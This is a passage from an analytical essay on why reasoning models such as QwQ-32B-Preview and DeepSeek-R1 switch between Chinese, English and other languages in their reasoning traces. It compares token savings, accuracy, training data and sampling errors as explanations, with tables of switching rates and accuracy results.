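The switch saved one token, but the English word is also clearer, since 无意义 can mean "meaningless" in everyday speech and 未定义 can suggest "not yet defined".

The saving is tiny compared with the length of the trace. On Chinese MATH500 prompts, QwQ-32B-Preview switched 7.22 times per problem, with 217 tokens between switches, which implies about 1,567 tokens per answer. The 7.22 switches include those back into Chinese, so the average answer contained about 3.6 English passages. If each passage saved one token, the total saving would be about 0.2 per cent of the answer's tokens.

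A more generous estimate counts all the English tokens, which made up 4.28 per cent of the total, or about 67 per answer. If each replaced two Chinese tokens, as "undefined" did, the model would save 67 tokens, or about 4 per cent. But the ratio for ordinary text is much closer to even. In the two published comparisons for Qwen tokenizers, Chinese took between 0.90 and 1.025 times as many tokens as English. At those rates, the English passages would take between 60 and 69 tokens in Chinese, so the effect of switching would range from adding 7 tokens to saving 2.

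In the polar-coordinates trace, the model also wrote the same term in both languages, first as 正x轴 and later as "positive x-axis". Unless the two take the same number of tokens, the model used the longer version at least once, so something other than token count must have influenced the choice.

### Which kinds of switch could save tokens

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* sorts QwQ-32B-Preview's switches into four kinds: short phrases, technical terms, fixed formulas, and complete changes of language when the model is stuck.

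The most common switches involve short phrases, such as "undefined". Token count could explain some of these switches, but probably not all. In another example, the model was writing in English about similar triangles and replaced "similar" with the Chinese 相似. If "similar" is a single token, as "undefined" is, the switch could not have saved any tokens.

Technical terms are also plausible candidates. The model wrote "Cauchy", "Pythagorean identity" and "polynomial long division" in otherwise Chinese sentences. The paper suggests that the model has limited capacity to store specialised vocabulary in several languages. Token cost might also contribute, especially for foreign names, which Chinese usually spells out by sound. For example, "Cauchy-Schwarz inequality" in Chinese is 柯西-施瓦茨不等式, which has eight characters and a hyphen. But a tokenizer can join several characters into one token, and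 the paper gives no token counts for these terms.

Set phrases such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer" are harder to explain by token count. In one answer, the model wrote in Chinese that the final answer was 13535, then added the English heading "Final Answer". The heading was redundant, so omitting it would have used fewer tokens than writing it in either language. The paper suggests that the model may have learned such phrases from examples during fine-tuning.

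In the fourth kind, the model gets stuck and changes language completely. In one trace, the model writes in Chinese that the problem may contain an error, then continues in English with "perhaps the problem is to show that CD = 4". Because these passages are long, the ratios for ordinary text are a better guide than counts for single words. On Qwen's tokenizers, 1,000 tokens of Chinese prose would become roughly 976 to 1,111 tokens in English, so the switch might use 24 fewer tokens or 111 more.

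The timing of these complete switches is also evidence against token savings as the explanation. If English took fewer tokens, the model could have used it from the start instead of switching only after it had difficulty. The paper suggests that changing language may help the model "clear its mind" or find new cues, though the model often fails to solve the problem even then.

### Switches between Chinese and English

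On MATH500, the models switched far more often when the prompt was in Chinese. The table gives the percentage of problems with at least one switch:

| Model | Chinese prompts (%) | English prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4 | 0.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 29.2 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 23.6 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.2 | 0.0 |

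R1 provides the clearest evidence against the idea that models switch languages to save tokens. Chinese prose takes about 16 per cent fewer tokens than English on DeepSeek's tokenizer, so many words and phrases must take fewer tokens in Chinese. If R1 tended to choose whichever version took fewer tokens, some of these Chinese words and phrases should appear in its English traces. None did in 500 problems, which suggests a true rate below about 0.6 per cent. But R1 switched from Chinese to English in more than a quarter of its answers to Chinese prompts.

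R1's training rewarded it for staying in one language, which may explain why switches are rare. But that reward should discourage switches in both directions, so it doesn't explain why they go only one way. The researchers also used greedy decoding, which could hide a weak tendency to use Chinese.

R1's English passages were also very short. Its figures imply about 3,000 tokens per answer to a Chinese prompt, only about 11 of them in English. At the token ratio for ordinary prose, the same content would have taken about two fewer tokens in Chinese. A difference that small could hardly have encouraged or discouraged the switches during training.

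The direction of switching is also hard to reconcile with trace lengths. When *EfficientXLang* assigned the reasoning language, Chinese traces were shorter than English ones by 21 per cent for R1 and 28 per cent for Qwen 3. A model that had learned to shorten its traces by changing language should switch from English to Chinese.

QwQ-32B-Preview's own lengths are less consistent:

| Problem set | Chinese prompts, mean tokens | English prompts, mean tokens |
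|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 2,093 | 2,224 |
| Gaokao Cloze | 1,517 | 2,474 |
| AIME 2024 | 11,095 | 6,742 |

Gaokao Cloze has 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. Answers to the Chinese prompts were 39 per cent shorter than those to the English ones, yet the paper reports that the model still tended to switch from Chinese into English. On AIME 2024, the Chinese prompts led to much longer answers, but the set has only 30 problems, and at least one Chinese answer reached 32,768 tokens.

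The Gaokao result also helps with a weakness of the MATH500 comparison. MATH500 was written in English, and the researchers translated it with GPT-4o and corrected the translations by hand. The model might therefore have reasoned in English on the Chinese prompts because it had seen the originals in training, or because the translations followed English phrasing. The Gaokao questions were written in Chinese, so neither explanation applies to them.

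Models sometimes switch from English to Chinese. In one answer to an English puzzle about invented currencies, QwQ-32B-Preview finished its calculation in English, wrote in Chinese that the consistent result was 6 Trinkets, and returned to English. The Chinese part was one short clause, so it could have saved at most a few tokens.

Tina, the small model whose training checkpoints the paper also examined, is a bigger exception, with switches in 25 to 100 per cent of its answers to English questions. But Tina is built on a Qwen model, and Chinese saves few or no tokens on Qwen's tokenizers.

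### Prompts in other languages

Wang and colleagues studied 15 languages, using questions from many school and university subjects and logic puzzles called Knights and Knaves, in which the model has to work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. Models mostly reasoned in the prompt's language when it was English or Chinese. They mixed languages more when the prompt was in Arabic, French, Hindi or Japanese, often using English, Chinese or both.

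Some traces contained languages that were less expected. With Arabic prompts, the 70-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 used English, Persian and Chinese alongside Arabic. The 32-billion-parameter version used English, Spanish and Chinese. That model is built on Qwen 2.5, whose tokenizer needs slightly more tokens for Spanish (a premium of 1.45) than for Arabic (1.39). Switching from Arabic to Spanish would therefore save no tokens, while switching to English would save about 28 per cent.

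The Persian and Spanish results may include detection errors. Persian uses a version of the Arabic script, and fastText could mistake a short Arabic line for Persian. Lines that are mostly names and symbols are also hard to classify, though the confidence threshold should remove many of them.

Wang and colleagues measure mixing by entropy, which is zero when a trace uses one language and rises as the lines are spread more evenly across several. For R1 on the logic puzzles, entropy was 0.48 with French prompts, 0.22 with Hindi, 0.06 with Arabic and 0.01 with Japanese. Mixing was higher with French than with Hindi, although Hindi takes about three times as many tokens as English on DeepSeek's tokenizer, which might lead us to expect the most mixing with Hindi. We can't tell from entropy whether a model avoided Hindi, because a trace written entirely in English in response to a Hindi prompt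 has zero entropy, just like one written entirely in Hindi.

Mixing also tended to increase as the puzzles grew from two characters to eight. A language's token premium doesn't depend on how many characters a puzzle has, so the premium alone can't explain the increase. Harder puzzles may need longer traces, in which switching could save more tokens, but a model would respond to that only if training had favored shorter traces.

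### Why Arabic and Spanish prompts lead to different languages

For *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens collected CORE, a set of about 7,000 reasoning traces from 15 models, with prompts in 18 languages. Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts often led to traces that mixed the prompt's language with Chinese, usually with Chinese dominant. Most other prompt languages led to traces dominated by English. Lin and Jurgens excluded English prompts from these measurements because such prompts rarely cause switching.

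Token cost could explain why a model leaves Hindi, but it does not easily explain this split between Chinese and English. The table uses Câmara's premiums to estimate the saving from each switch, if the model writes the same content:

| Switch | Saving on Qwen 2.5 (%) | Saving on DeepSeek-V3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi to English | 81 | 66 |
| Hindi to Chinese | 83 | 72 |
| Arabic to English | 28 | 28 |
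| Arabic to Chinese | 35 | 40 |
| Spanish to English | 31 | 29 |
| Spanish to Chinese | 38 | 40 |

On both tokenizers, Chinese offers the larger saving whatever the prompt's language. Arabic and Spanish also offer almost the same savings. If models chose the language that takes the fewest tokens, they should switch to Chinese on both Arabic and Spanish prompts, or to English if the tokenizer encodes English in fewer tokens than Chinese.

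The comparison would be more convincing with separate results for each model. CORE covers about 140 of the 1,890 possible combinations of model, prompt language and data set, with about 50 traces for each. The Arabic traces may therefore come from a different group of models than the Spanish traces. Nine of the 15 models come from Chinese companies. If those models supplied more of the mixed Arabic traces, Chinese would appear more often in them for reasons unrelated to the prompt's language.

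Whether researchers count tokens or words can also change which language counts as dominant. With Qwen 2.5's tokenizer, the same content takes about five times as many tokens in Hindi as in English. A trace with equal content in both languages would therefore look mostly Hindi if researchers counted the model's tokens. CORE's language identification counts words, which avoids most of this distortion.

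### Saving tokens and using a familiar language

Switching from Hindi to English or Chinese saves many tokens, but it also moves the model to a language in which it performs much better. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by blocking all tokens outside a chosen script. On the logic puzzles with Hindi prompts, the 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 solved 5 per cent when restricted to Devanagari, 60 per cent in Latin script and 28 per cent in Chinese characters. The token saving and the accuracy gain could therefore each explain a switch away from Devanagari.

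The choice between English and Chinese is more informative. For this model, Chinese would save slightly more tokens than English, but Latin script, which here probably means mostly English, gave more than twice the accuracy. If the model usually switched from Hindi to English, familiarity would be the better explanation. If it usually switched to Chinese, token savings could still be the reason, although saving two more percentage points seems a weak reason to accept much lower accuracy.

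The evidence is mixed on which language a model switches to. Wang and colleagues found that in the 70-billion-parameter version, the share of Latin script in Hindi traces rose with difficulty, while the share of Devanagari fell. In CORE, however, Hindi prompts often led to Chinese-dominated traces. This doesn't fit well with the accuracy results for the distilled R1 models, but CORE also includes other models and tasks.

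Lin and Jurgens find that when models switch languages, they often translate parts of the prompt into a language with more training data. They compare this to people who switch to their stronger language when they struggle in a weaker one. This explains why models leave Hindi or Thai, and it could allow for different models switching to different languages. It doesn't explain why Arabic and Spanish prompts would lead the same model to switch to different languages, if they do.

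### Switches that need more tokens

Switches into a language that needs more tokens are better evidence, because a general saving cannot explain them. The table shows how many tokens the new language takes for the same text, compared with the language the model left:

| Model | Switch | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | English to Chinese | 1.13 |
| o1 | English to Persian | 1.33 |
| o1 | English to Hindi | 1.53 |
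| DeepSeek-R1 | Chinese to English | 1.19 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Arabic to Spanish | 1.04 |

The Persian ratio comes from OpenAI's single sample greeting, so it is only a rough guide. The others come from Câmara's counts of legal text. The Arabic-to-Spanish ratio is too close to 1 to show a real increase in tokens, but it gives no sign of a decrease. Users also reported o1 switching to Thai, but no premium for Thai on o1's tokenizer is available.

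The reports about o1 are the most varied evidence but also the least reliable, because they are anecdotes without counts. Slashdot reports that some experts think o1 was "just as likely" to switch to Hindi, Thai or another language as to Chinese. If that were accurate, it would be hard to reconcile with token efficiency as the explanation, since Hindi needs about a third more tokens than Chinese on o1's tokenizer and English needs fewer than either.

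Ted Xiao of Google DeepMind wrote in a post quoted by TechSpot that recent models often switch to Chinese partway through "hard" reasoning traces. His observation agrees with the later finding that language mixing increases with difficulty, though he gave no figures either.

These ratios are averages, so some Chinese terms in o1's English reasoning may still have saved tokens, but checking this would require the hidden traces.

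### The missing count

No published study appears to have calculated D for a large sample of natural switches. The count for "undefined" shows that a switch can save a token, but not how often switches do so.

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* uses a detection program that records each switch's direction, position and surrounding text. This is much of what is needed to measure how switching changes the token count. The tokenizer is public, so the researchers could translate a random sample of the switched passages and count the tokens in both versions. They would have to do the same for passages where the model did not switch.

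They have already made a related comparison to train a small program that predicts whether a switch will help. At each of many positions, they generated complete answers with and without a switch. On Gaokao Cloze alone, they collected 2,670 examples, including some switches they forced the model to make. They also treated a switch as more likely to be helpful if the answer without it took substantially more tokens.

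The paper does not report the average difference in length. That figure would show whether switching tends to shorten the rest of the answer, which affects the total token count more than saving one or two tokens on a word. It would still combine the effects of the tokenizer and verbosity, but calculating D for the natural switches in the same sample would show how much of any saving came from the tokenizer.

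## Accuracy, training data and sampling errors as competing causes

The direction of the switches gives little support to the idea that models switch languages to save tokens, so something else probably causes many of the switches. A model might switch to a language in which it gets more answers right, or to one that was common in its training data. It might also sample a token from another language by accident.

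### Blocking switches

If models switch because another language helps them reach correct answers, blocking the switches should lower accuracy. If they switch because it uses fewer tokens, blocking should lengthen the traces but leave accuracy about the same, unless the longer traces hit a length limit.

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* tests this on QwQ-32B-Preview with constrained decoding. At each step, the software removes every token of the blocked language and picks the most probable remaining token. With Chinese prompts on MATH500, the unconstrained model answered 90.6 per cent of the questions correctly. Blocking English lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, a net loss of 28 correct answers out of 500. A paired t-test, which compares the two results question by question, gave p = 0.0017, so chance alone would rarely produce such a gap.

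A shortage of tokens can hardly explain the loss, because the researchers kept doubling the token limit until the model finished or began to loop. So the English words must have helped in some other way, or blocking them must itself have done harm.

On Gaokao Cloze, the Chinese examination questions, blocking English instead raised accuracy. The paper attributes this to the model's relative strength in the two languages. Without a block, the model scored 87.7 per cent with Chinese prompts and 84.3 per cent with English ones, probably because such questions in its training data are mostly in Chinese. On MATH500, it scored slightly higher in English, at 92.6 per cent.

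QwQ-32B-Preview kept switching to English on the Gaokao questions, where a model that switched only when English improved its chances would have stayed in Chinese. This suggests that switching is a habit that usually helps and sometimes doesn't, which fits poorly with the paper's description of language mixing as a "deliberate strategy". The Gaokao result needs some caution because, with only 118 questions, a gain of one percentage point is about one question.

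The paper itself raises the main objection to the method, which is that hard blocking may lower performance by adding a constraint. When the software removes the token the model was about to write, the model has to continue from a less probable one. This might disrupt its reasoning even if the blocked language had no advantage. The Gaokao gain shows that this harm isn't always large enough to lower accuracy, but the harm could still account for part of the 5.6 points. A better control would block equally probable Chinese words that have Chinese synonyms and measure how much accuracy falls.

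### Switches that help and switches that hurt

The researchers' paired answers, with and without a switch at a given position, show how often a single switch matters. They called a switch helpful if only the version with it was correct and harmful if only the version without it was. Adding up the published counts gives these totals:

| Problem set | Positions tested | Helpful (%) | Neutral (%) | Harmful (%) |
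|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 11,651 | 8.8 | 83.0 | 8.2 |
| Gaokao Cloze | 2,670 | 14.3 | 75.7 | 10.0 |

Most switches didn't affect whether the answer was correct, so an immediate gain in accuracy can't explain them individually. On MATH500, helpful switches barely outnumbered harmful ones. These counts don't show the average effect of a natural switch, because they include some switches that the researchers forced and because long traces contribute more positions than short ones. Some of the helpful and harmful cases must also be due to chance, since changing any word early in a long trace can alter what follows.

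The program trained on these examples then blocked switches it predicted would be harmful and forced ones it predicted would help. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.62 percentage points on MATH500 and 2.92 on Gaokao Cloze. On the Gaokao questions, 66.8 per cent of the interventions pushed the model towards English, so some English seems to help even where Chinese is the stronger language. But each Gaokao test used only about a fifth of the 118 questions, so the average gain is less than one question per test.

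### Forcing a script

Wang and colleagues restricted whole traces to particular scripts but let the models write their final answers freely. The table gives the average accuracy of three distilled versions of R1 on the Knights and Knaves puzzles:

| Prompt language | No restriction (%) | Prompt's own script (%) | Latin only (%) | Chinese characters only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83 | 82 | 82 | 57 |
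| French | 70 | 71 | 71 | 51 |
| Chinese | 66 | 65 | 56 | 65 |
| Arabic | 31 | 29 | 45 | 41 |
| Japanese | 32 | 33 | 53 | 31 |
| Hindi | 35 | 5 | 59 | 39 |

The accuracy explanation predicts that these models will stay in English or Chinese when the prompt is in one of those languages, and will leave Arabic, Japanese and Hindi for a language in Latin script, most likely English. The models do mostly stay in English and Chinese. Token count gives them no comparable reason to stay in English. Two of the three models use Qwen's tokenizer, on which Chinese takes about as many tokens as English or slightly fewer. But forcing Chinese characters on English prompts lowered accuracy by 25 points, a loss that would far outweigh a saving of a few per cent in tokens.

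The models do not reliably reason in the script that gives more accurate answers, though. With Hindi prompts, they scored 35 per cent when free to use any script and 59 per cent when restricted to Latin script. If accuracy alone determined the language, the unrestricted models would have reasoned in Latin script.

The figures for Hindi and Arabic have another problem. When the models were restricted to the prompt's own script, Latin script and Chinese characters, they scored an average of 48 per cent on Hindi prompts and 44 per cent on Arabic ones, both 13 points higher than with no restriction. The models normally write almost entirely in those three scripts when responding to such prompts, so the restriction should have changed very little. It must have affected the traces in some way besides the choice of language.

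The tokenizer may be partly responsible. Wang and colleagues sorted tokens by the script of their characters, but some tokens contain only part of a character and so belong to no script. Qwen 2.5 probably splits many Hindi characters this way, given how many tokens it uses for Hindi. If the software blocked those fragments, the models could hardly have written Hindi, and the 5 per cent figure would be a poor measure of how well they reason in it.

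The rows for English, French and Chinese are more reliable, since keeping the model to the prompt's script changed accuracy by no more than a point on average. The Chinese row also provides a rough check on the MATH500 experiment. Restricting Chinese traces to Chinese characters changed the three models' accuracy by +2, −3 and −2 points, so blocking Latin script did much less harm here than blocking English did to QwQ-32B-Preview. The distilled models normally write far less English in their Chinese traces, so the restriction removed less.

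### Holding a model to the user's language

The clearest evidence for the accuracy explanation comes from *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested six reasoning models on mathematics and science questions in 11 languages. In one condition, the prompt asked the model to reason in a particular language. In a second, the trace also began with a sentence in that language saying that the model would think in it. Neither condition blocked any tokens, so the models could still write anything.

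The opening sentence raised the share of AIME traces in the requested language from 46.3 to 97.9 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter distilled R1, but accuracy fell from 25.5 to 17.0 per cent. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 40.3 to 33.4 per cent. Across the six models and three sets of questions, accuracy fell in 17 of 18 comparisons. The exception was the same model on easy school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 70.2 to 71.7 per cent. It had already used the requested language in 94 per cent of those traces without the opening sentence.

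Qi and colleagues found that models were consistently more accurate when the opening sentence asked for English than when the same kind of sentence asked for another language, even if the question wasn't in English. The sentence itself might distract a model, but that can't be the whole explanation. Switching from French or Thai to English can therefore improve accuracy. English also takes fewer tokens than either, so tokenizer efficiency would favour the same switch, but saving tokens alone would not make more of the answers correct.

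### Evidence that mixing goes with wrong answers

By contrast, Xie and colleagues found in *Logic-RL* (2025) that responses without language mixing were more accurate on logical reasoning tasks, according to Wang and colleagues. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* objects that this result comes from a smaller model and a single set of logic puzzles. That limits how far the result applies, but MATH500 is also a single set, and the Gaokao result shows that the effect of mixing can differ between sets even for the same model.

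In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens analysed 80,532 responses from three models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them to find which features of the traces were associated with correct answers. They adjusted for differences between models, languages and questions. The odds of a correct answer were 1.54 times as high for traces mainly in English as for traces mainly in the prompt's language. If 50 per cent of the traces mainly in the prompt's language led to correct answers, about 61 per cent of those mainly in English would.

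Frequent switching was associated with wrong answers, while a more even balance of languages was associated with correct ones. These findings are compatible because a trace that changes language once, halfway through, is evenly balanced but has a single switch, while a trace that changes at every other word has hundreds. The link between frequent switching and wrong answers is weak, and it was not statistically significant in the study's first collection of about 7,000 traces.

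None of this shows that frequent switching causes errors, since a struggling model may both switch more and fail more, even after adjusting for question difficulty. Still, the result weighs against the claim that switching generally improves reasoning. It suggests that a model benefits from spending most of the trace in its stronger language and gains little from moving back and forth.

### Difficulty and the length of the trace

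Switching becomes more common as problems get harder. Wang and colleagues found that mixing entropy rose from elementary to high-school to college mathematics questions, going from 0.11 to 0.32 to 0.39 for the 70-billion-parameter distilled R1 and from 0.04 to 0.27 to 0.35 for Qwen3-32B. Scientific and technical subjects also had more mixing than the humanities, although the models' accuracy didn't suggest that the scientific and technical questions were harder.

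Some of the increase in language mixing on harder problems may be measurement error, because advanced mathematics contains more lines made up of symbols, which the language detector can easily misclassify. But mixing also generally rose with difficulty in the Knights and Knaves puzzles, which contain almost no formulas.

Longer traces also have more chances to switch. Suppose every token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a switch. A trace of N tokens then contains at least one switch with probability:

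1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N

If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of switching languages at each token, the chance of at least one switch is about 10 per cent in a 1,000-token trace and 63 per cent in a 10,000-token trace. Harder problems that produce longer traces would therefore show more switching even if switching were no more useful for solving them. But length doesn't explain the whole increase. On MATH500, *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* found that QwQ-32B-Preview also switched slightly more often per token in longer traces, and wrote a larger share of them in the other language.

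The accuracy explanation predicts more switching on harder problems, because a model can solve easy ones in either language and gains nothing by switching. R1's results are consistent with this, since its accuracy differed widely between languages on AIME 2025 but hardly at all on the easier MATH500.

Tokenizer efficiency could also predict the increase if long traces risked running out of tokens. Switching should then stay rare until traces approach the limit, and rise sharply there. But mixing already increases between elementary and high-school mathematics, where most traces should be far too short for the limit to matter.

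A length penalty does not explain the observed pattern any better. Under standard GRPO, it would push models towards the language with fewer tokens most strongly on questions they always solve, which is the opposite of that pattern.

Late switches, such as those a model makes when it is stuck, also save few tokens. If Chinese takes 16 per cent fewer tokens than English, switching to Chinese four-fifths of the way through a trace shortens it by only about 3 per cent.

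### The data-labelling proposal

Ted Xiao proposed Chinese data-labelling firms as a possible cause. In a post quoted by TechSpot, he wrote that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic buy expert-level reasoning data in science, mathematics and programming from outside firms, and that "many of these data providers are based in China." Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, suggested that closed models learn from open datasets, many of them Chinese.

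Both proposals predict switches to Chinese whether or not Chinese saves tokens. This helps them explain the switches in o1, whose tokenizer uses no fewer tokens for Chinese on average. Xiao's version also predicts that the switches are concentrated in technical subjects, where companies need expert data.

Chinese data firms do not explain why users also saw o1 switch to Hindi, Thai and Persian. Those reports are anecdotes, so switches to Chinese may still have been much more common, and the other switches may have had a different cause. The explanation also requires that Chinese text reached the model, but a firm in China can deliver data in English, and neither Xiao nor Delangue gave evidence that Chinese text did reach it.

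Chinese training data also doesn't guarantee switches to Chinese. QwQ-32B-Preview and R1 come from Chinese companies and were almost certainly trained on a lot of Chinese text, but on MATH500 they switched overwhelmingly from Chinese to English. The language that appears most often in a model's training data for a given task may matter more.

### The share of each language in training

A broader version of the training-data explanation is that models move towards the languages most common in their training data. Qi and colleagues say English and Chinese are the most common languages in the training data of the models they studied, though they give no percentages. When the 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 failed to reason in the requested language on AIME questions, it nearly always used English or Chinese.

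The results for individual languages are hard to explain by token cost. Averaged over questions in 11 languages, the model reasoned in Russian in 96 per cent of traces when asked for Russian, but in French in only 4 per cent when asked for French. Almost all of the other traces where French was requested were in English. Russian probably takes more tokens than French on Qwen 2.5's tokenizer, since its premium is 1.74, compared with 1.45 for Spanish, a close relative of French. Switching to English would therefore probably save more tokens for Russian than for French, yet the model switched far more often when asked for French.

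The amount of training text doesn't obviously explain this contrast either, because French and Russian are both widely used online. A shared script might explain it, since French uses the same letters as English and Japanese shares many characters with Chinese. When asked for Japanese, the model reasoned in Chinese in 74 per cent of traces and in Japanese in 5 per cent. A few shared words or characters could lead a model to switch from a weaker language to a stronger one, but Russian, written in Cyrillic, lacks this overlap. This is only a guess, and it doesn't fit Lin and Jurgens's finding that Chinese dominated the traces for Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts.

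Wang and colleagues also used the logit lens to look for a preferred language inside the models. This method converts a model's intermediate calculations into the token it would produce if it stopped there. With Hindi prompts, the tokens from the 70-billion-parameter distilled R1 were mostly in Latin script through most of its layers, and Devanagari appeared only in the last ones. As puzzles became harder, the use of Latin script rose both inside the model and in its traces. Across the models and scripts tested, the correlations between script use inside the model and in its traces were between 0.72 and 0.996. These correlations cover only seven levels of difficulty, and some agreement is automatic because the last layers determine what the model writes. But the result fits a model that learned mostly from English and has to convert its work into Hindi.

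### Changing the training but not the tokenizer

The most direct way to separate the effects of training data and tokenizer efficiency would be to train two copies of a model on the same data with different tokenizers. No published study appears to have done this for reasoning traces. In several experiments, researchers have instead changed the training and kept the tokenizer essentially the same.

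DeepSeek made its distilled models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on traces from R1. On the logic puzzles, Wang and colleagues found that this raised average mixing entropy from 0.07 to 0.23 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 0.17 to 0.26 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. With Arabic prompts, the Llama model's entropy rose from 0.08 to 0.51. Distillation did not change how many tokens each language needs for the same text, so tokenizer efficiency can't explain the increase on its own. But distillation also taught the models to write long traces, which gave them more opportunities to switch.

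Training can also remove most switching. Qi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 on 100 worked solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. It then reasoned in Thai or Telugu almost every time when asked to, and in Japanese about 80 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell, as it did with the opening sentence. So 100 examples were enough to keep the model reasoning in Thai almost every time, even if switching would have saved tokens.

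R1 and two models distilled from it, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, use three different tokenizers but switched languages at similar rates with Chinese prompts on MATH500. We would expect this if the distilled models learned to switch from R1's traces. The models also differ in size, so the comparison is suggestive but not controlled.

### Sampling errors

Some foreign words in a trace may have no purpose. Ordinary sampling occasionally picks an unlikely token, and a fault in the software that runs the model can make unsuitable tokens much more common by giving them a high probability. The trace may then fill with fragments from many scripts, because the vocabulary contains tokens from all of them.

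Jozdien's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters before returning to a coherent answer. One R1 trace broke down into jumbled English with what looks like a Vietnamese word just before the final answer. If this were normal for R1, any explanation of language switching would have to account for it.

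A later forum post, *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, suggests that the company hosting the model was to blame. Its author, who uses the name nostalgebraist, repeated the R1 experiment with the same code but a different host. R1 answered 100 difficult science questions several times each, and GPT-4o graded how hard the traces were to read:

| | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
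| Traces scoring 7 or more (%) | 20.3 | 0 |
| Correct answers (%) | 36.6 | 40.5 |
| Incorrect answers (%) | 40.3 | 28.8 |

The gibberish disappeared and the answers improved. On the questions where the original traces had been least legible, the share of incorrect answers fell from 78 per cent with the first host to 48 per cent with the second. Jozdien replied that the argument was "pretty convincing" and that poor hosting had contaminated the results. Nobody appears to have reviewed this informal report, and DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so there is no official version to compare. The report also leaves the results for QwQ untested.

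Unlike ordinary language switching, gibberish of this kind should have no consistent direction, make little sense in context and vary with the host and its settings. QwQ-32B-Preview's switches on MATH500 went mostly from Chinese to English, formed meaningful words and sentences, and occurred with greedy decoding, which involves no random choice. The researchers ran that model on their own machines. They accessed R1 through OpenRouter, as Jozdien had, but found no switches in its answers to 500 English prompts, so gibberish is unlikely to have affected those results much.

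A single stray Chinese word, picked by chance during sampling, could begin a real switch because it makes further Chinese more probable. This could explain some of o1's switches to Hindi, Thai and Persian, even if those languages offer no advantage. If so, switches should become rarer when sampling is less random, which anyone can test on an open model.

### How the causes can combine

These causes can act together on a single switch. The English word "undefined" saved QwQ-32B-Preview a token and avoided an ambiguity, and it is probably also more common in the model's training data for this context. In an example from *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, the program that predicts helpful switches replaced the Chinese name of the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality with the English one. The paper's explanation is that the English term is better established. If the English name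 also takes fewer tokens, we can't tell from that switch alone which advantage mattered.

Terms that take few tokens are often also familiar to the model, because a frequent term is more likely to have its own token and the model learns it more reliably. To separate the two effects, researchers would need familiar terms that take many tokens or rare terms that take few. They could also add a single token for a common Chinese term, train the model further so that it learns the new token, and check whether it stops using the English word. A control model with the same extra training but no new token would show how much of the change came from the training itself.

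Several causes can also contribute at different stages. Random sampling might produce the first English word in a Chinese trace, the training data would then make a fluent continuation in English likely, and RLVR would reinforce the whole trace if the answer was correct. A difference in token count would contribute only if training also favoured shorter traces.

The table sets out what each cause would predict if it acted alone:

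| Cause | Direction of switches | Effect of harder problems | Effect of blocking switches | Effect of changing only the tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token cost | Towards the language that takes fewer tokens | More switching mainly near a length limit | Longer traces, with accuracy unchanged unless they reach a limit | Switches change direction if the other language now takes fewer tokens |
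| Accuracy | Towards the language in which the model solves more problems | More switching where the languages differ in accuracy | Lower accuracy | Little change unless accuracy in each language changes |
| Training data | Towards the language most common in training for that subject | More switching if hard material is mostly in another language | Higher or lower accuracy, depending on whether the habit suits the problem | Little change |
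| Sampling errors | No consistent direction | More switches per trace because traces are longer, but not per token | Accuracy unchanged or higher | No systematic change |
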